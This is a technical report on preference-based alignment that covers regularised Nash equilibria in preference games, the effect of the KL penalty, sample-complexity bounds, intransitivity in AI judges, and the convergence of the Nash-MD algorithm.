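| Response | $y$ | $a$ |
| Reference policy | $\mu$ | $\pi_0$ |
| Weight of the penalty | $\tau$ | $1/\eta$ |
| Penalised preference | $P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')$ | $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ |

In the theory of Ye and colleagues, a large $\eta$ therefore means a weak penalty, but in their experiments $\eta$ is the penalty's weight, so a large value means a strong one. They also call the equilibrium of the penalised game a von Neumann winner, although in general some policy beats it more than half the time. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the clearer name "regularized von Neumann winner". This report uses the name "regularised equilibrium" and the symbol $\pi_\tau$.

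### A single equilibrium and its form

If the opponent's policy $\pi'$ is fixed, the term $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu)$ is a constant. What remains is the penalised reward problem of ordinary RLHF, with the win rate $P(y\succ\pi')$ as the reward of response $y$. The best response is therefore

$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi')/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the win rate and averaging over the responses of any policy $\pi$ gives

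$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) = \tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

Every other policy thus falls short of $\hat\pi$ by exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\hat\pi)$, so there is only one best response.

An equilibrium exists because the payoff is concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's, which is enough for a more general version of the minimax theorem. As in the game without a penalty, each policy in an equilibrium pair also forms an equilibrium with itself. It is then its own best response:

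$$\pi_\tau(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_\tau)}{\tau}\right).$$

The policy appears on both sides, so finding it usually takes an iterative algorithm.

To see that only one policy satisfies this equation, suppose that $p$ and $q$ both do. Dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \frac{P(y\succ p) - P(y\succ q)}{\tau} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every response. Now multiply both sides by $p(y)-q(y)$ and add up over all responses. The constant drops out because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

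$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q,p) = \frac{P(p\succ p) - P(p\succ q) - P(q\succ p) + P(q\succ q)}{\tau}.$$

By antisymmetry, the numerator is $\tfrac12 - 1 + \tfrac12 = 0$, so both KL divergences must be zero and $p = q$. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in a general theorem on concave games.

If every judge is indifferent, every policy is a von Neumann winner, but the only regularised equilibrium is $\mu$. With many prompts, the equation holds separately for each one.

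### Two responses

With only A and B, the equation has an explicit solution. If the policy gives A with probability $p$, then A beats a response drawn from the policy with probability $0.7 - 0.2p$, and B does so with probability $0.5 - 0.2p$. The difference is 0.2 for every $p$, so if the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the odds of A to B are $e^{0.2/\tau}$.

| $\tau$ | Probability of A | Win rate of "always A" against this policy |
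|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 59.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 52.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.999999998 | 50.0% |

The von Neumann winner always gives A. At $\tau = 1$ the regularised equilibrium is still close to the reference policy, even though judges prefer A by more than two to one.

A penalty of this size would have much less effect in reward-based training, where rewards can differ by 5 or 10. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the equilibrium can change the reference odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. A value of $\tau$ that works well with a reward model therefore can't simply be reused in a preference game.

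The penalty also smooths the von Neumann winner's jump at an even split. When support for A rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the probability of A at $\tau = 0.01$ rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

### How far the equilibrium is from a von Neumann winner

No policy gets the better of $\pi_\tau$ in the penalised game, so $P_\tau(\pi_\tau\succ\pi') \ge 1/2$ for every $\pi'$. Moving the penalties to the other side gives a guarantee about actual win rates:

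$$P(\pi_\tau\succ\pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

If the opponent is $\mu$, the last term is zero, so the regularised equilibrium wins at least half the time against the reference policy, however strong the penalty is. If the opponent is a von Neumann winner $w$, the left side is at most 1/2, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\mu) \le \mathrm{KL}(w,\mu)$. The regularised equilibrium is at least as close to the reference policy as every von Neumann winner.

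The guarantee weakens for other opponents as they move away from $\mu$. With three responses and a uniform reference, a policy's KL divergence from $\mu$ is at most $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 1/2 by at most $\tau\log 3$. This bound is 11 percentage points at $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.1 points at $\tau = 0.01$.

An uneven reference allows a larger loss. In the three-person cycle, let $\mu$ give $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At $\tau = 0.1$, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.63, 0.07, 0.30), and $y_3$ beats it 59.4% of the time. At $\tau = 0.01$, the equilibrium is about (0.34, 0.29, 0.37), close to the even mix, and $y_3$ beats it 50.8% of the time. Although $y_1$ is the most likely response under the reference, $y_3$ becomes the most likely under the weaker penalty because it beats $y_1$.

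Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) use the bound in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* to approximate a von Neumann winner. To reach a duality gap of $\epsilon$ in the original game with $N$ responses and a uniform reference, they set $\tau = \epsilon/(4\log N)$. The penalty then contributes at most $\epsilon/2$ to the gap, which leaves the other half for the algorithm's own error. This works well for a short list of responses, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, $\log N$ is about 2,160, and a gap of 0.1 would require $\tau$ to be about 0.00001. A uniform reference is also unsuitable for text because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, most responses drawn from it would be meaningless.

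A realistic reference policy has a similar problem. Suppose $\mu$ gives a particular long text with probability $e^{-200}$. A policy that always gives this text has a KL divergence of 200 from $\mu$, so at $\tau = 0.01$ the guarantee against it is no better than $1/2 - 2 = -1.5$, a lower bound that every probability satisfies.

The penalty can also cause a real loss. Suppose all judges prefer this text to every other response, and all other responses tie with one another. The text's win rate is then always 0.5 higher than any other response's, so the penalised game multiplies its odds by $e^{0.5/0.01} = e^{50}$. Its probability at equilibrium is still only about $e^{-150}$, even though a policy that always gave this text would win almost every comparison with the equilibrium policy. The equilibrium would favour the text only if $\tau$ were below 0.0025.

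This is a smaller problem than it seems, because a good answer usually has many equally good variants. If one in a thousand responses from $\mu$ is good, an opponent can draw from $\mu$ and keep only those responses. This opponent's KL divergence from $\mu$ is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, however long the responses are. At $\tau = 0.01$ it can therefore win at most 57% of the time. How often the reference gives any good answer matters much more than the probability of each exact wording. If the reference almost never gives a good answer, even a weak penalty can keep the policy from giving one.

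Ye and colleagues note that when the penalty is weak enough to ignore, an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium wins at least $1/2 - \epsilon$ of its comparisons with any opponent. For long texts, the penalty may be that weak only if $\tau$ is much smaller than a developer would choose. Tiapkin and colleagues measure a policy's shortfall as $1/2 - \min_{\pi'} P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')$, which is zero for $\pi_\tau$ even when some opponent beats it nearly every time in actual comparisons. A proof that this shortfall converges to zero therefore doesn't show that the policy converges to a von Neumann winner.

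### When a restriction separates preference from reward

Even when a Bradley-Terry model holds, maximising reward and maximising win rate can favour different policies if the choice of policy is restricted. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, $y_1$ had to be twice as likely as $y_2$, and the policy with the highest average reward lost narrowly to always giving $y_3$. Without that restriction, always giving $y_2$ would have had both the highest average reward and the highest win rate.

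Munos and colleagues point out that a penalty can replace the rule. The policy can first set the probability of $y_3$ and then divide the rest between $y_1$ and $y_2$. A strong KL penalty towards the split (2/3, 1/3) in the second step keeps the policy close to the old rule, so the same conflict arises.

The penalty in $P_\tau$ is different because it applies to all three responses at once, but it also leads reward maximisation and the preference game to different solutions. With a uniform reference, reward maximisation raises the log-odds of $y_3$ over $y_1$ by 32% as much as it raises those of $y_2$ over $y_1$, for any $\tau$. In the preference game with a weak penalty, the figure is about 20%, so changing $\tau$ alone cannot make the two solutions match.

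### Replacing the win rate with log-odds

Ye and colleagues mention another payoff that removes this difference. Instead of the probability that judges prefer $y$ to $y'$, the first player receives the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{1-P(y\succ y')}.$$

Under a Bradley-Terry model, this equals $r(y) - r(y')$. The penalised game then becomes

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)\Big) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'}[r(y')] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu)\Big).$$

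The first bracket depends only on the first player's policy and the second only on the opponent's, so each player can ignore the other and solve an ordinary RLHF problem. For responses A and B, the log-odds are $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, so the equilibrium policy chooses A with probability 0.70 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.9998 at $\tau = 0.1$. With win rates as the payoff, these probabilities were 0.55 and 0.88.

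The log-odds game doesn't need a Bradley-Terry model. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the payoff, so the game is zero-sum and the uniqueness proof still works, provided that the log-odds are finite. But without a penalty, its solution is not quite a von Neumann winner. In the earlier population split 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the von Neumann winner gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, while the log-odds game gives them about 0.52, 0.19 and 0.29.

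The choice between win rates and log-odds as the payoff matters more when actions have random outcomes. In an earlier example, judges narrowly preferred a risky action to a safe one, even though the risky action's expected reward was 2.3 lower. A payoff based on win rates therefore favours the risky action. The average log-odds equal the difference in expected reward, so a payoff based on log-odds favours the safe action.

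Ye and colleagues say that they use win rates mostly for historical reasons and that their analysis would need only slight changes for log-odds. But win rates have practical advantages. A single yes-or-no comparison gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of a win rate, whereas no fixed number of comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of log-odds. Log-odds are also infinite when judges are unanimous.

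### Quantal response equilibrium

Zhou and colleagues call the regularised equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It describes players who choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In its standard form, the probability of an option is proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the option's average payoff against the other players. When the reference policy is uniform, this is the equation for $\pi_\tau$.

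The random errors that justify the Bradley-Terry model also explain this formula. Suppose a player sees each response's win rate plus an independent Gumbel error multiplied by $\tau$, and picks the response that looks best. With a uniform reference, the player picks each response with the probability given by the formula. A reference that isn't uniform adds $\tau\log\mu(y)$ to what the player sees for each response. At $\tau = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as likely as another under $\mu$ gains 0.23 over it, so the other needs a win rate 23 percentage points higher to be picked equally often. For the text with probability $e^{-200}$, the added term at $\tau = 0.01$ is $-2$, which is more than any difference in win rates can offset.

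In McKelvey and Palfrey's theory, $\tau$ describes how error-prone people are. In preference learning the designer chooses it, and the randomness is deliberate.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that this equilibrium depends only on average win rates. A response that wins 60% of the time against each of the opponent's responses counts the same as one that always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure, which can give more weight to bad results. Both players still share one equilibrium policy, with the same exponential form but the risk-adjusted win rate in place of $P(y\succ\pi_\tau)$.

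## What a known preference model and a finite class of models assume

The regularised equilibrium depends on win rates, so a learner needs a way to obtain them. Munos and colleagues assume the learner can look up the win rate for any pair of responses, and they study how to compute the equilibrium. Ye and colleagues assume it gets only single yes-or-no answers from judges, and they study the statistical question of how many answers it needs.

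Solutions to the two problems can be combined. Suppose a preference model $\hat P$ gives the win rate between any two policies to within 0.03, and an algorithm finds a policy whose penalised preference under $\hat P$ is at least 0.49 against every opponent. The KL penalties are the same under $\hat P$ and the true $P$, so the policy's penalised preference under $P$ is at least 0.46 against every opponent.

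### A model that anyone can evaluate

Munos and colleagues' setting assumes that the algorithm can evaluate $P$ exactly, that $P$ describes one fixed population of judges, and that $P$ is antisymmetric. The first assumption is realistic if $P$ is a trained network, since a developer can run the network on any pair. But the guarantee then applies to the network's preferences, not to those of the people it models.

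The combined guarantee above needs a bound on the model's error for every pair of policies, because a model with low average error on the training data can still have a bad von Neumann winner. With 1,000 responses, for example, a model could be exactly right about every pair except those involving one bad response, which it wrongly predicts will always win. The model is right about 99.8% of pairs, but its von Neumann winner always gives the bad response, which may lose to every other response when people judge.

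Antisymmetry can also fail, because a network reads the two responses in some order. Suppose it favours whichever comes first, so that two equally good responses each get a win rate of 0.6 when placed first. The two orders then add up to 1.2, and the arguments for a game value of 1/2 and for self-play with a single learner no longer apply. This position bias has a simple remedy, which is to evaluate both orders and average:

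$$\tilde P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12\big[\hat P(y,y') + 1 - \hat P(y',y)\big].$$

The result is always antisymmetric, and in the example it is 1/2. It is exactly right only if both responses gain equally from coming first. If $y$ gains 0.10 and $y'$ gains 0.04, an error of 0.03 remains.

Ye and colleagues instead swap the order of the responses at random during training. This discourages position bias but does not force the probabilities from the two orders to add up to 1, as their theory requires. Neither method removes a bias towards a kind of response, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is already perfectly antisymmetric. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists two such biases in language models used as judges, a preference for long answers and one for their own.

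### One fixed population

$P$ is an average over judges, so disagreement between them does not violate the premise of a fixed population. But the average depends on who the judges are. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They fitted a mixture of three Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ranking. One ranking, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of comparisons. Another, which protects people of high status, such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and the third for 15%.

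Suppose the two larger groups always disagree about a pair of responses, and the third group splits evenly. The response that the 59% favour wins 66.5% of comparisons. If a company recruits annotators with the two larger shares reversed, the same response wins only 33.5%, and the other becomes the von Neumann winner. Collecting more data from the same annotators would not reveal the problem.

An AI judge can further narrow the range of preferences represented. Chawla and colleagues found that the answers of one model, Gemma 4 31B, fitted a single ranking similar to that of the 59%. A policy trained on this judge's preferences would be an equilibrium for something like the majority view, and the preferences of the 26% would have almost no influence on it.

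Even with the right population, an average win rate doesn't show how opinion is distributed. A response that wins 90% of the time with half the annotators and 10% with the rest has the same average as one that wins half the time with everyone. Horwitz and colleagues allow their risk measures to apply across groups of annotators as well as across the opponent's responses. A measure that counts only the less satisfied half would score these two responses 0.1 and 0.5.

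### Learning from a finite list of candidates

Ye and colleagues do not need exact evaluation. They give the learner a finite class $\mathcal P$ of antisymmetric candidate preference functions and assume that it contains the true one (realisability). They also assume independent comparisons and an equilibrium oracle that can return the regularised equilibrium for any candidate.

The size of the class enters their bounds only through its logarithm, for a reason that takes a few lines to show. Fix one wrong candidate, and let $\Delta$ be the root-mean-square difference between its win rates and the true ones, over the pairs that the data come from. After $n$ independent comparisons, the probability that this candidate explains the answers at least as well as the truth does is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. Adding up these probabilities for all candidates with an error of at least $\Delta$ gives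 at most $|\mathcal P|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$, which is below $\delta$ once

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal P|}{\delta}.$$

With a million candidates, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 3,400 comparisons are enough. With a billion candidates, the number rises only to about 4,700.

Realisability matters because more data cannot correct for a class that lacks the true preference model. For example, no Bradley-Terry model fits the three-person cycle. A larger class is more likely to contain the true model but increases $\ln|\mathcal P|$.

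Independence is easy to violate. If a thousand people each answer once about the same evenly divided pair, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the error rises to 11 points if the thousand answers come from twenty people who each repeat their own answer fifty times. Rankings can also violate independence. Wang and colleagues show that under one standard model, a judge's ranking of $K$ responses yields about $K/2$ independent comparisons, but they doubt that a person ranking several copies of the same two responses would judge each pair independently.

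Assuming an equilibrium oracle leaves open how to compute the equilibrium. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest Munos and colleagues' algorithm as a reasonable approximation, but the convergence proof for that algorithm covers policies stored as a table with one probability per response, not large neural networks.

### Counting the settings of a neural network

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ different settings, so it defines a finite class, with

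$$\ln|\mathcal P| \approx 16\times 10^9 \times 0.693 \approx 11 \text{ billion}.$$

For learning from a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall in the penalised game by

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the comparisons that matter. Even if $C$ is only 1, a million comparisons give a bound of about 600. The reference policy's own shortfall is never above 1/2, so a bound of 600 is no better than a guarantee available without any training. The bound falls below 1/2 only after about 1.4 trillion comparisons, and reaching 0.1 takes about 35 trillion.

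Ye and colleagues note that their results extend to infinite classes through covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of representative functions such that every function in the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them. Its logarithm replaces $\ln|\mathcal P|$, at the cost of a small approximation error. If each function has $k$ parameters between 0 and 1, and a grid with spacing 0.01 is fine enough, the grid gives about $100^k$ representatives, and the logarithm is about $4.6k$.

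For a billion parameters, that is still 4.6 billion. Covering numbers help a great deal only when many parameter settings give nearly the same function, so that far fewer representatives are needed. This may well be true of trained networks, and a bound too loose to be useful doesn't mean that learning fails. But the theorem can't explain why learning succeeds unless someone also shows that the effective class is small.

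### Classes with more structure

Wang and colleagues' algorithm for judges who compare whole runs also assumes realisability, and its bound depends on the logarithm of the class size in the same way. Their wrapper for judges who compare final states needs no preference class.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, keep the class small by building structure into the preferences. They describe each response by a known vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and set

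$$P(y\succ y'\mid x) = \sigma\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y')\big).$$

The link function $\sigma$ is known, and the learner has to estimate the matrix $\Theta$. This matrix is skew-symmetric ($\Theta^\top = -\Theta$), so swapping the responses reverses the sign inside the link and antisymmetry holds automatically.

If each response has a two-dimensional feature vector of unit length, the expression inside the link is a constant times the sine of the angle from one response's vector to the other's. Three responses whose vectors are 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle. With the logistic link and a constant of 0.80, each beats the next with probability 2/3, which reproduces the three-person cycle with the constant as the only unknown parameter. A Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in the features is also a special case. Adding a feature that always equals 1 and letting $\Theta$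 pair it with the others turns the expression into $r(y)-r(y')$.

Lee and colleagues also limit the rank of $\Theta$ to $2r$, so it combines at most $r$ two-dimensional patterns of this kind. With 1,000 features, an unrestricted skew-symmetric matrix has 499,500 free entries, but one with $r=5$ has 9,945 degrees of freedom. By the rough grid count above, the logarithm of the covering number is about 46,000 instead of 4.6 billion. Ye and colleagues' bound would still require about 150 million comparisons to reach a shortfall of 0.1, again with $C=1$.

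Earlier work on general preferences often used features of the pair, but Lee and colleagues argue that practical systems provide only features of single responses. Their model is small because it makes strong assumptions. Realisability requires features that capture everything judges care about, and the link must be known and have a slope above some positive constant. Wang and colleagues needed these conditions on the link only for hidden rewards. The low rank allows Lee and colleagues to bound regret when the learner can collect new comparisons.

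### Dependence on the data distribution

Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses appear in the data. For reward models, they prove that if no Bradley-Terry model represents the preferences exactly, then for any distribution of responses there is another, covering the same responses, that leads to different fitted rewards even with unlimited data.

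The proof uses the fact that the fit reproduces each response's average win rate. Suppose the fitted model is wrong about $y$ against $y'$. If we make $y'$ more common in the data by halving the probability of every other response, the true average win rate of $y$ moves towards its true win rate against $y'$, while the old fit's prediction moves towards the model's incorrect value for it. The old rewards no longer reproduce the average, so the new fit must differ.

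A preference model takes both responses as input, so it can learn each pair's win rate separately. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model recovers the true win rate for every pair that appears, however rarely. Munos and colleagues add that with limited data or an approximate model, the distribution of pairs still affects the learned win rates.

A learned preference model can be wrong about responses that are rare in the data, and this can change its von Neumann winner. In the three-person cycle, suppose that $y_1$ makes up 98% of the responses in the data and $y_2$ and $y_3$ make up 1% each. Among 10,000 random pairs, about 196 compare $y_1$ with $y_2$, but only about two compare $y_2$ with $y_3$. Since $y_3$ beats $y_2$ a third of the time, it has a one-in-nine chance of winning both of those comparisons. A model that simply records win rates would then have $y_3$ beating both other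 responses, so its von Neumann winner would always give $y_3$, even though $y_3$ usually loses to $y_2$.

The advantage is therefore limited to errors that more data cannot fix. There is also no advantage when a Bradley-Terry model is correct, because the fitted rewards are then the same, up to a constant, for any distribution. Munos and colleagues expect that developers can keep a preference model and update it with new data during training, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues reuse all earlier comparisons but retrain the preference model in each round.

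### How often preferences are intransitive

A general preference model is worth its extra complexity only if scores fail in practice. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which the psychologist Amos Tversky found that individuals made intransitive choices. In a population, cycles require disagreement, and the Moral Machine data contain plenty of it, but disagreement doesn't guarantee a cycle. If 59% of judgements on every pair followed one strict ranking, every majority would follow that ranking and there could be no cycle.

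Recent measurements mostly concern AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, tests whether judges' choices among three answers form a cycle. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* reports that studies consistently find intransitivity common, and worse in weaker judges. But noise alone can produce cycles. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time, even though all the true win rates are 1/2.

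Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models about the same pairs many times to separate noise from structure. The models chose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. If preferences come from one score per option plus independent, identically distributed noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C should be at least the larger of those two win rates. They measured the average shortfall from this rule and compared it with the shortfall in simulations where a single ranking governed every choice.

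The shortfall was larger than noise could explain, even with the prompt and option order fixed. The excess was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. These models are fairly small, so the largest current ones may be more consistent.

Failing the test is good evidence against a single score, but weaker evidence of cycles. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, the rule fails even though A ranks first and C last. Chawla and colleagues do report a real cycle, in which gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

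Inconsistencies also appeared in questions with correct answers. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 13.8% of triples that included Denver broke the rule, against 5.7% overall. City sizes cannot form a cycle, so these violations reflect the model's errors. If a developer uses an AI judge as the preference model, the equilibrium may therefore randomise because the judge's mistakes form cycles, even if the people the judge stands in for agree on a ranking.

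### Equilibria under an uncertain preference model

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, propose to plan for such errors. They use the term "fragile consensus" for a policy that relies on margins too slim to distinguish from noise. Instead of one preference function, they consider every function close to the estimate $\hat P$. The distance is the KL divergence between the two predictions for a pair, added up over all pairs, and it may not exceed a radius $\rho$. The policy then maximises its result against the worst combination of opponent and preference function:

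$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\;P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Suppose A is estimated to beat B 51% of the time, and $\rho = 0.0008$. The true rate may then be anywhere from about 49% to 53%. Without a KL penalty towards the reference policy, the ordinary von Neumann winner always gives A and could win as little as 49% of the time against B. The robust policy gives A with probability 0.75 and wins at least 49.25% of the time against any opponent. The improvement is small because the ordinary winner could fall only about one percentage point below 50%.

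The guarantee holds only if the true preference function lies within the radius $\rho$, which must be large when there are many responses. With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs. If the learner estimates each pair's win rate from 1,000 comparisons, the errors add up to a divergence of about 2.5 on average, so $\rho$ must be at least that large. But the worst-case function may differ from the estimate on only one pair, and a divergence of 2.5 is enough to change an estimated win rate of 90% to zero. The robust policy would then guard against an error that 1,000 comparisons have practically ruled out.

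The problem is also hard to solve because, once the opponent has chosen its best reply, finding the worst preference function means minimising a concave function, which is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve a substitute game with four players, which choose the policy, the opponent, the preference function and a penalty weight for moving away from the estimate. Apart from a small truncation error, the value of this game is a lower bound on the true robust value. It falls short by at most $\rho$ times the smallest allowed penalty weight, which must be at least $1/(4\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0008$, the shortfall is at most 0.002, but with $\rho = 2.5$ the limit is 6.25, far too large to be informative about a win rate.

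## Computing the equilibrium when the preference model is known

Once a developer treats a trained preference model as exact, they can compute an equilibrium without collecting more human judgements. The methods differ in how many updates they need, which equilibrium they approach, and whether the last policy is good or only the average of all the policies is.

### Why self-play circles

In self-play with Hedge, each round multiplies the probability of every response $y$ by $e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$ and rescales. Suppose a von Neumann winner $\pi^*$ ties with every single response, as the even mix does in the three-person cycle. Then

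$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) + \log\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P(y\succ\pi_t)-1/2)}.$$

The exponents average to zero under $\pi_t$ and the exponential function is convex, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is never negative. Self-play therefore never gets closer to this winner. If the policy starts at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) with $\eta = 1$, it circles the even mix about once every 65 rounds, and the KL divergence grows by just under 1% a round. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

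With small steps, the average of the policies still approaches the winner, but keeping an average of language models takes a lot of storage. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so 10,000 versions would take up 160 terabytes. Some methods also need the old versions during training. In fictitious play, a classic method from 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones.

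### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the current policy itself converges to the regularised equilibrium $\pi_\tau$. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve an objective while penalising the distance moved in each step. Hedge is the member of this family that measures the distance by KL divergence.

Each step of Nash-MD first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

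$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

The new policy then does well against this mixture without moving far from it:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\big[\eta\,P(\pi\succ\pi_t^\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t^\mu)\big].$$

The solution has an explicit form in terms of log-probabilities, where $c$ is the same for every response:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\mu(y) + \eta P(y\succ\pi_t^\mu) + c.$$

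In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, $\eta = 5$ and the reference policy gives each response half the time. Then $\eta\tau = 0.5$, so forming the mixture halves the log-odds of A to B. The update then adds $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the halved log-odds, because A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's against any opponent.

| Step | Log-odds of the policy | Log-odds of the mixture | Probability of A |
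|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.85 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |

The distance to the limit halves at every step, and the limit is the regularised equilibrium.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues covers any number of responses and any antisymmetric preferences, including cycles. At every step,

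$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

The proof has two parts. The first concerns the mixture. Its log-probabilities are a weighted average of those of $\pi_t$ and $\mu$, up to a constant, and bounding that constant gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_t^\mu) \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_t) + \eta_t\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\mu) - \eta_t\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^\mu,\mu).$$

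The second concerns the move from the mixture to the new policy. The mixture beats itself exactly half the time, so a standard inequality for mirror descent gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_t^\mu) + \eta_t\big[\tfrac12 - P(\pi_\tau\succ\pi_t^\mu)\big] + 2\eta_t^2.$$

When we combine the two inequalities, the KL terms and the win rate add up to $\eta_t[\tfrac12 - P_\tau(\pi_\tau\succ\pi_t^\mu)]$. This sum can't be positive, because the equilibrium's penalised preference over any opponent is at least 1/2. Dropping it leaves the theorem's inequality. The proof is short because the mixture policy appears in both the win rate and the penalty.

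With a fixed step size, the inequality guarantees only that the divergence falls to about $2\eta/\tau$. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the steps according to $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, and an induction gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ the right side is $800/(T+1)$, which guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. At that point the policy and the equilibrium differ by at most about seven percentage points in the probability they give any event. The reference policy is already within a KL divergence of $1/(2\tau) = 5$ of the equilibrium, so the bound guarantees no improvement on it until step 160.

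The bound depends on neither the number of responses nor the smallest probability under $\mu$, which matters for text, where the first is huge and the second tiny. It can also be very loose. In the example with A and B, three steps at $\eta = 5$ bring the divergence down to 0.0035, and the theorem's schedule, which starts at $\eta = 10$, reaches the equilibrium in one step. Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, allows $\eta_t^2/8$ in place of $2\eta_t^2$, which reduces 80,000 steps to 5,000.

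### Playing the current policy instead of the mixture

Ordinary online mirror descent on the penalised game differs from Nash-MD in one term. It also measures distance from the mixture, but it plays against the current policy:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\mu(y) + \eta P(y\succ\pi_t) + c.$$

Munos and colleagues did not expect this kind of self-play to converge in the last iterate at a comparable rate. They cite its tendency to circle and note that the guarantee for the same update in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* depends on the inverse of the smallest reference probability. The guarantee has no practical value if that probability is $e^{-200}$.

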